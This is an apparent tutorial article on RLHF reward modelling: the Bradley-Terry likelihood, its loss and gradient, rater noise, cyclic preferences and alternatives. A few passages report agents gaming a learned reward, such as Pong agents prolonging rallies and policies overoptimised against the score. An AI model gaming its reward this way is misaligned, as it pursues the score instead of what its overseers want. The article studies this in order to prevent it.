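# Bradley-Terry reward models for trajectories, and how a pretrained policy becomes the reward model

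## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Usually, people compare two examples of what the system did and pick the better one. Engineers train a second network to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people picked, then train the system to earn high scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), training simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short video clips. Developers of language models began using the method in 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

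### Policies, trajectories and reward models

In this example, a game character starts on a small island with three exits, at the left, middle and right. A good run to an exit takes about ten seconds, and the designer wants the character to go left every time. The setting is much simplified from a video-game experiment in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

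The policy is the network that chooses the character's actions. It uses the last few screen images to compute a probability for each button and joystick position, and the software draws an action from those probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one run, here every image and controller input until the character leaves the island or time runs out. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The same terms apply to a language model. Its actions are tokens (words or parts of words), the user's prompt takes the place of the first image, and one complete response is a trajectory.

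Engineers can train a policy by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the actions recorded in human data. Training lowers the average of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots)$ over the data, where $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives to the action $a_t$ that a human player took after seeing the images $o_t, o_{t-1}$ and so on. A character trained this way heads for each of the three exits about as often as human players did, because nothing in the recordings marks the left exit as the one the designer wants. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more probable.

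In textbook reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to give behaviour scores that agree with human choices.

Policies and reward models can share most of their structure. The backbone, which is all of a network except its final output layers, turns raw images or text into a list of numbers called features. A policy's output head, the action head, turns these features into probabilities over actions or tokens, while a reward model's scalar head turns them into a single number. A simple scalar head computes a weighted sum of the features. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

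### Why people compare instead of writing a formula

A programmer with access to the game's internal map could reward the character for each step towards the left exit. A policy that works from screen images has no such map, and nobody has a formula for moving like a good human player, if the designer wants that too. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. But people can recognise the behaviour they want when they see it, and that can be enough to train a policy. The same researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

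Besides this practical difficulty there is a mathematical one. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments, and gives efficient algorithms for determining whether a suitable one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks that trade off several objectives or require risk aversion. Learning from comparisons does not by itself remove this limitation, since a reward model that scores each step in isolation is also a Markov reward. The argument for learning from comparisons therefore rests mostly on the practical difficulty.

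Lambert doubts that human preferences form a single function. People's preferences drift over time, depend on how the options appear on screen, and may not be transitive (someone can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). At best, a reward model reduces a judgement with many dimensions to one number. This objection is fair, but it applies to any single-number reward, including one a programmer writes by hand.

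People could demonstrate the behaviour instead of comparing runs, but demonstrations are often expensive or impossible. Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, for example. Liu and colleagues make the same point about text, where choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. People could also score each run out of ten. Many accounts of RLHF overstate how certain it is that comparing is easier than scoring.

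Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also compared reward models trained on each kind of label. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. A computer supplied exact scores for these tests, so they measured how useful the labels were, not how well people could provide them.

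There is some direct evidence that human scores are noisy. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated trajectories of simulated robots, and they frequently gave different ratings to trajectories that had earned similar rewards from the simulator. Still, agents trained on simulated, noise-free ratings did only slightly better than agents trained on the human ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists less bias and less inconsistency among the benefits of comparisons, but notes that each comparison carries relatively little information.

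The findings on speed and effort conflict. In a 20-person study in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which proposes ratings as an alternative, participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. A comparison took 62% longer on average, and more than twice as long for a simulated running robot whose clips looked much alike. Participants also found comparing more demanding. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), by contrast, users found choosing between two clips slightly but consistently easier than marking a position on a scale. However, that scale ran from one clip to the other, so nobody had to score a clip alone, and the scale answers gave better results overall.

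These studies give stronger evidence that comparisons are consistent than that they are fast. When the game designer compares two runs, she does not have to decide whether a hesitant run to the left exit deserves a six or a seven, or remember an hour later what a six meant, but she does have to watch both runs to give one answer.

### The usual order of work

In the example, training goes through six stages.

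1. Engineers train a policy by imitation learning on a large collection of human play. This pretrained policy can steer the character to an exit some of the time, whereas a character that acts at random would rarely get away from its starting point.
2. They continue imitation learning on a small set of chosen demonstrations, such as clean runs to each of the exits. The result is the fine-tuned policy. Fewer of its runs go astray, but it still has no leaning to the left.
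3. The fine-tuned policy plays the game many times, and the engineers record the trajectories. Because the software draws actions at random from the policy's probabilities, the runs differ from one another.
4. The designer watches the runs in pairs and marks the one she prefers. A run to the left exit beats a run to the middle, and a direct run to the left beats a roundabout one.
5. Engineers fit the reward model to these choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score.
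6. The fine-tuned policy plays again, now with the reward model scoring each run, and reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable.

Most of the human labour falls in the fourth stage, and it can be light. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per answer, so a whole task took between half an hour and five hours. They could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

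Not every project follows this order. Christiano and colleagues skipped imitation and began with an untrained policy. They collected clips, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so new comparisons kept arriving as the agent's behaviour changed. For language models, the standard for some years was OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert describes as three steps: fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. By 2026, many developers had extended this process by going through several rounds, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where software can check the answer, and training specialist models whose skills they then combine in one model.

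### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Data is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the model's training data. In RLHF, the term can refer to a problem with either the policy or the reward model.

An out-of-distribution input is behaviour unlike what the reward model was trained on. Suppose the character kept to the paths in every run the designer compared, but starts hopping along the top of a wall during reinforcement learning. The reward model still scores the wall-hopping, even though no human ever compared runs that included it. Such inputs tend to become more common as training goes on, because training changes the policy that produces the runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the resulting "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of behaviour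 people compared and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's behaviour.

Collecting more comparisons of the fine-tuned policy's runs may not fix a reward model's errors on a later policy's runs. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that a reward model cannot reproduce human judgement exactly. The model with the fewest errors on the fine-tuned policy's runs is then generally not the best model for a later policy's runs, even with unlimited data from the fine-tuned policy.

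Out-of-distribution behaviour is behaviour by the trained agent that is unlike anything in the data used to train its policy or reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw such behaviour in the table-tennis game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

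Each problem can make the other worse. If the reward model scores an unfamiliar input too highly, the agent is rewarded for unfamiliar behaviour, which gives the reward model more unfamiliar inputs. But either problem can also occur alone. Suppose some human players reached the left exit by jumping off a ledge, but the fine-tuned policy never did so in the runs the designer compared. If the character later starts making that jump, the reward model has to score an out-of-distribution input, even though the behaviour appears in the human data. Conversely, a policy trained only by imitation has no reward model to mislead it, but its small errors can still add up and lead it into situations that no human player got into.

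Fresh human comparisons of the new policy's runs show whether the reward model is accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Someone still has to look at what the agent does to find out whether it behaves strangely, because even with an accurate reward model, the agent may keep odd habits that it learned elsewhere.

Overoptimisation is training a policy against a reward model for so long that the score keeps rising while the true quality of the behaviour stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

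A KL penalty is the usual way to restrain the policy. It grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, most often the fine-tuned one. This keeps the agent's runs closer to those that people compared, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy.

Two questions about the reward model remain. The first is how to turn many comparisons, each recording only that one run beat another, into a number that can train a policy. Engineers also have to choose the weights from which reward-model training begins. These can be random, or come from a pretrained network, or come from the policy itself with its action head replaced by a scalar head. The second question is what is gained by starting from the policy, and whether doing so makes out-of-distribution behaviour any rarer.

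## The Bradley-Terry likelihood and its loss

The standard method for turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that gives each item a positive number, its strength. If run A has strength $p_A$ and run B has strength $p_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is A's share of the total:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

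A run with four times the strength of another should therefore win four comparisons in five.

Strengths must be positive, but a scalar head can output any number. Engineers therefore treat the output as the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log p$, and call it the score. Replacing each $p$ with $e^r$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the form that reward models use:

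$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so two runs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred.

Suppose the reward model scores a run to the left exit at 2.0 and a run to the middle exit at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the designer prefers the left run is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. The strengths, $e^{2.0} = 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, give the same probability, $7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82$.

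### Where the formula comes from

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about raters that lead to this formula. Every item has a fixed true value, and the only randomness is in which rater is drawn. The rater sees each item's true value plus a personal bias, and picks the item that looks better to them.

The result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model if the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The rater's impression of A therefore has density $e^{r_A - x}\exp(-e^{r_A - x})$ at $x$, and the impression of B falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{r_B - x})$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible $x$ gives

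$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_A - x} \exp\left(-(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})\,e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where the substitution $u = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into that of a simple exponential.

Nobody has observed these biases, so the Gumbel distribution is an assumption made for convenience. Normally distributed biases give a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically easier to work with. They also note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in each comparison rather than in the raters.

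Christiano and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry model to Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, just as the difference between two runs' scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. In the usual Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points, and the left run's lead of 1.5 equals about 260.

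The two uses differ greatly in how many comparisons there are per item. On the Chatbot Arena website, people vote on the answers of competing language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models when Sun and colleagues described it, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ unrelated scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

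Reward modelling still works because the network computes every score from features of the run, so a comparison of two runs also changes the scores of other runs that share their features. Statisticians had tried this by 1973 with scores that were weighted sums of known features, which reduces the problem to logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. Sun and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks, proving that the fitted score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the features are fixed, the true reward varies smoothly with them, and the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Their error bound grows as preference probabilities approach 0 or 1, so they advise comparing items that are fairly close in quality. If everyone prefers A to B, the comparisons give little information about how much better A is.

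### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimising a loss. When a person chose A over B, that comparison contributes

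$$L = -\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}\right)$$

Published work uses both versions, which Lambert shows are equal. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$ if the designer chose the left run. If she chose the middle run, or pressed its button by mistake, the loss is $-\log 0.18 = 1.70$.

When people call two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the answer as half a vote for each clip, so the loss is the average of the losses for preferring each clip. This average is 0.95 for the example pair and would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal. The researchers discard pairs that people decline to compare.

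The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the scores. Writing $d$ for the chosen run's score minus the rejected run's,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_A} = -(1 - \sigma(d)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_B} = 1 - \sigma(d)$$

Gradient descent raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. These amounts are proportional to $1 - \sigma(d)$, the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make.

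| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Badly mispredicted pairs therefore have the greatest effect on training, and pairs the model already predicts correctly with confidence have almost none. Similarly, a surprise win changes both players' Elo ratings much more than an expected win does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, states that the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores. The formula contradicts this, because it gives such pairs a push of one half and badly mispredicted pairs a push of nearly one.

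The Bradley-Terry loss also gives each score a direction to move in. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, contrasts this with reward models that generate a rating as a word and are trained with reinforcement learning. When such a model generates a wrong rating, training makes that rating less likely but does not indicate whether the right one is higher or lower.

In a network, the push reaches the weights $\theta$ through both scores at once:

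$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1 - \sigma(d))\,\left(\nabla_\theta r_A - \nabla_\theta r_B\right)$$

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. If two runs match until the last second, comparing them mostly affects how the network scores that second. This is useful when the designer's choice depended on that second, but her choice doesn't show which of the remaining differences she cared about.

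### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability, the loss and the gradient are unchanged. Comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, so a positive score does not mean a run is good.

With language models, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The loss would then stay the same if the reward model added a different constant for every prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report that their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a standard test, and they warn that a score should be compared only with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would constrain the differences between these constants. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons produced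 better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, they used existing reward models in place of human raters, who may find it hard to judge whether a poem for one user is better than tax advice for another.

Doubling both scores, to 4.0 and 1.0, widens the gap between them and raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, so the data can favour one gap over another. The size of the fitted gap depends on how consistently people choose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, makes this explicit by writing the probability as $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$. The rationality constant $\beta$ is zero for a rater who answers at random and grows without limit as the rater becomes perfectly consistent. Fitting can recover only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so if the designer answers more carefully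 next week, the fitted gaps will widen even though the runs are no better.

Suppose she prefers the left run to the middle run in nine comparisons out of ten. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.9, which means the left run's score is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ points higher. If she prefers the left run ten times out of ten, no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss. The loss per comparison is 0.20 at a gap of 1.5, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the scores apart.

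Likewise, with any number of runs, if the scores rank every compared pair correctly, doubling them all lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimize it. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite best fit when each item has its own score. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. Reward-model data doesn't meet this condition when each response appears in only one comparison. Sharing features between responses helps, but a large network can often still fit every label, including the mistaken ones. Even a scalar head on a fixed backbone can usually do so if there are at least as many features as comparisons.

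*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls this runaway effect "over-optimization". It is closer to overfitting, since it can happen without a policy exploiting the scores.

Engineers use several remedies, often together. An L2 penalty raises the loss in proportion to the squares of the numbers it applies to. If the designer always picks the left run and the loss includes 0.1 times the sum of the two squared scores, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of about 1.6, with the scores at about 0.8 and −0.8. In practice, engineers apply the penalty to the network's weights, which limits the scores indirectly. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons (about 37%) and adjusted the penalty's strength until the loss on these was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

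A simpler remedy is to stop training early. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons to avoid overfitting, and Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice. Stopping early keeps the scores finite, but their spread then depends partly on the learning rate and the stopping point.

A reward model is more likely to overfit when many comparisons share a prompt. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. According to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when these pairs were scattered through the training data as if independent. The training procedure instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same step and averaged their losses.

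*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* changes the loss by adding a term that grows as the predicted probability nears 1. It proves that the new loss has a finite minimum for each pair, which rules out infinite scores, though a finite score can still be wrong.

Engineers can rescale the scores after fitting. Christiano and colleagues give them a mean of zero, since the comparisons don't determine where they are centered, and a constant spread. They also train several reward models on different samples of the data, and rescale each one before averaging so that a model with large scores does not dominate the average. Ziegler and colleagues rescale to a mean of zero and a variance of one on text from the original language model. Rescaling puts the reward in a convenient range for reinforcement learning and makes it easier to choose the strength of a KL penalty.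 It cannot correct a poor fit, because it doesn't change the order of the runs or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

### Mistakes and disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some wrong answers from raters. Under the model, these errors are common when two runs have similar scores and disappear as the gap between the scores grows. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the true scores of two responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raters who follow the model pick the better response only 67% of the time.

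But people also make slips that have nothing to do with how close the runs are. They press the wrong key or look away. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

which lowers the example's 0.82 to 0.79 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

The change matters most for surprising answers. Under the plain model, when a choice goes against a five-point lead, the loss gradient on each score has magnitude 0.99. With 10% random answers, the magnitude is only 0.11, because a random answer is now the more likely explanation. The gradient peaks at 0.63, when the choice goes against a lead of about 1.5 points, and shrinks for larger leads. This protects the reward model from stray labels, but also makes it slower to correct its own confident errors.

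The adjustment does not stop the gap between scores from growing without bound, and it widens the gap when it assumes more noise than there is. If the designer prefers the left run in 96% of comparisons, the plain model fits best with a gap of 3.2. The adjusted model cannot predict a preference rate above 95%, so its best fit is an infinite gap.

Lee and colleagues tested how much noisy answers harm an agent. They trained simulated robots on four tasks using computer-generated raters, each with a different flaw. One reversed 10% of its answers, which gives twice as many wrong answers as answering at random 10% of the time. Another chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$. Others gave more weight to the end of the clip, skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, or declared ties. Two leading algorithms, both fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, performed fairly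 well with ties and skipped pairs. They often did poorly with the raters that gave wrong answers, including the one that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. So when comparisons are limited, noise can still harm the agent even if the reward model is based on a correct assumption about that noise.

Human raters often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and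 dropped pairs whose judgements were still far apart or averaged out to no preference.

Such cleaning removes mistakes, but also some genuine disagreement. That disagreement would have kept the fitted gaps small, so a reward model trained on the cleaned data may be more confident than the raters were as a group.

### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses at a time because reading the prompt takes effort, and with four responses people get more use out of each reading. If $b$ is the chosen response, the loss is

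$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

The published formula omits the minus sign. With two responses, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the same Gumbel derivation applies to four. For scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. If the person picks the first response, a gradient step on the scores raises its score in proportion to 0.31 (1 − 0.69) and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability.

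The Plackett-Luce model further extends Bradley-Terry to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Lambert notes that the developers of the Starling language models used a loss of this kind.

Both extensions assume that the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available. This assumption can fail when some responses are near-copies. In the game, the left run beats the middle run with probability 0.82. If a third run is almost identical to the middle one, the formula predicts that the designer will pick the left run only 69% of the time. A designer who chooses between exits would still pick it 82% of the time. This problem is plausible in practice because responses sampled from the same policy often resemble one another.

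### Cyclic preferences and divided raters

Giving each run a single score rules out circular preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. The Bradley-Terry model also determines the probability of each preference from the difference in scores. If people prefer A to B 82% of the time and B to C 82% of the time, each score gap is about 1.5. The gap between A and C is then about 3.0, so people should prefer A to C 95% of the time.

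A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. Suppose three designers rank the exits. The first ranks them left, middle, right; the second ranks them middle, right, left; and the third ranks them right, left, middle. By two votes to one, the group prefers left to middle, middle to right, and right to left. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three exits the same score, so it predicts even odds for every pair, although each vote was two to one.

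Raters who split into camps cause a problem even without a cycle. If half of them prefer the left exit and half the middle, the correct fit gives both exits the same reward. But a real sample might split 52 to 48 in favour of the left exit, which would put its reward 0.08 points higher. Swamy and colleagues note that a policy trained to maximise this reward will choose left almost every time, leaving half of the raters dissatisfied. A KL penalty would soften the effect, because such a small gain in reward justifies only a small change to the policy.

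Camps can also make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose every rater cares most about the exit and considers directness only when two runs reach the same exit, in which case 95% pick the direct one. The fitted scores are then 2.9 points higher for direct runs than for roundabout ones, with no difference between the two exits. The model therefore predicts that 95% of raters will choose a direct run to the left exit over a roundabout run to the middle one. Only about half will, because raters who favour the middle exit will still choose the run that reaches it. This violates the derivation's assumption that biases are independent from one run to the next, since a rater who favours the middle exit favours it in every run.

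One approach is to replace the single score with a distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. In the more general model, a response's distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp of annotators. The paper's best variant averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of similar size. But the two started from different language models, and the Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the four benchmarks, 68.3 to 63.9 and 66.7 to 66.1. Reinforcement learning also still needs a single number, so someone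 has to decide how to weigh the camps.

### Other ways to learn from the same judgements

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities. If the aim is to pick the best of several responses, the scores only have to put them in the right order. They call this order consistency. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as cubing every score, leaves the same response with the highest score.

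They propose a simpler method on this basis, which breaks up each pair and trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether it won or lost. The score is the classifier's output before its final sigmoid. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

The comparison covered more than 12,000 experimental set-ups, with six language models, two data sets and simulated raters whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and an established reward model graded the pick. Classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall advantage is striking because the simulated raters made errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which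 should have favored the Bradley-Terry models. However, all the reward models compared were small and used fixed features, so the result may not apply to reward models that retrain a whole backbone.

The order of the scores is also not always enough for reinforcement learning, because it maximises the average score. Suppose one policy always scores 1.0, while another scores 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. Squaring the scores preserves their order, but the averages become 1.0 and 1.62, so the second policy now has the higher one. Selecting the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, so it does not test for this problem.

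Another alternative is regression, in which people rate each response separately and the network learns to predict the rating. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper limit on how often the network puts pairs in the wrong order. Intuitively, if no score is off by more than half a point, any two responses more than a point apart must be in the right order.

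Earlier comparisons used different data for each method. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how often each model scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
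| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the regression model | 93.7 |

The margin and scaled versions use a rating of how strong each preference is, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin version subtracts this rating from the score difference before applying the sigmoid, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap for the same loss. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the rating. If the designer had called the left run much better, the example's loss of 0.20 would become 1.70 with the margin and 0.60 with scaling. Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank, according to Lambert.

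Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little if the training uses all the information in the labels. Their figures support this, since the best versions of the two methods differ by 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point on a test of this size. The gain from combining them is also modest. Regression has the practical advantage that its scores stay close to the 0-to-4 scale of the ratings, so an engineer can discard everything below a chosen threshold.

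Neither regression nor classification can represent cyclic preferences, since both still give each response one score. Swamy and colleagues drop the score and look for a minimax winner, an idea from voting theory. This is a mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. For the three designers, it means choosing each exit a third of the time. When one option beats all the others, that option is the minimax winner.

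The policy finds it by competing against itself. A rater or a trained preference model compares each new trajectory with a few dozen of the policy's recent ones, and the share of comparisons it wins becomes its reward. As the policy chooses one exit more often, whichever exit beats that one wins more often, which moves the policy back towards a mixture.

In tests with three options and cyclic preferences, this method came very close to the exact minimax winner, while a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model always settled on a single option. On simulated robot tasks without cycles, this method usually learned at least as fast as training on the reward model. When the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, it did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons and counting wins directly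 does not.

All of these tests used computer-generated preferences and let the method request unlimited comparisons, which would be expensive with human raters. People also don't always want a mixture. For example, none of the three designers asked for a character that picks a different exit each time, even though that behavior is fair to all three.

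## What the score of a trajectory stands for

The Bradley-Terry formula uses one number for each run, but a reinforcement learning algorithm must determine which of the run's many actions to make more probable. A ten-second run across the island contains 150 actions if the character acts 15 times a second. Researchers connect the run's number to its actions in three main ways, and the choice of method affects what a reward model can learn from comparisons.

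### Summed, whole-run and run-so-far scores

A summed score adds up a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues used this form, in which the network gives a reward $r(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation and action, and the logistic function takes the difference between the two totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right)$$

During reinforcement learning, the agent receives $r(o_t, a_t)$ at step $t$. This form is still common. For example, *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) fits the same formula and adds the resulting per-step reward to a second reward for varied behaviour.

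A whole-run score is a single number $R(\tau)$ for a complete trajectory $\tau$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(R(\tau_A) - R(\tau_B)\right)$$

The agent then receives no reward until the last step, when it receives $R(\tau)$. Reward models for language models usually work this way. InstructGPT, for example, received zero reward for every token but the final one, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

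A run-so-far score, or utility, covers everything up to a given moment. If $x_{\le t}$ is the run up to time $t$, the likelihood compares an earlier and a later moment of the same run:

$$P(t_2 \succ t_1) = \sigma\left(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\right)$$

The reward for a step is the change in utility, $U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$. Suppose the character's utility is 0 at the start, 0.4 after it turns onto the left path, 0.1 after it gets stuck behind a rock and 1.5 at the exit. The rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and 1.4, which add up to the total change of 1.5.

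Reinforcement learning gives an action credit by comparing the rewards that follow it with the rewards expected beforehand. The expectation usually comes from a value function, a network trained to predict the reward still to come. With a summed score, the turn onto the left path gets credit for its own reward and later ones, but not for earlier ones. With a whole-run score, the same final reward follows every action, so the algorithm relies mostly on the value function to tell which actions mattered. If the predicted reward jumps from 0.5 to 1.8 when the character takes the left path, the algorithm credits that turn. Without a value function, the algorithm reinforces every action in a good run equally, and only averaging over many runs reveals which actions mattered. With a run-so-far score, changes in the reward model's output show when the run got better or worse.

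### What comparisons leave open

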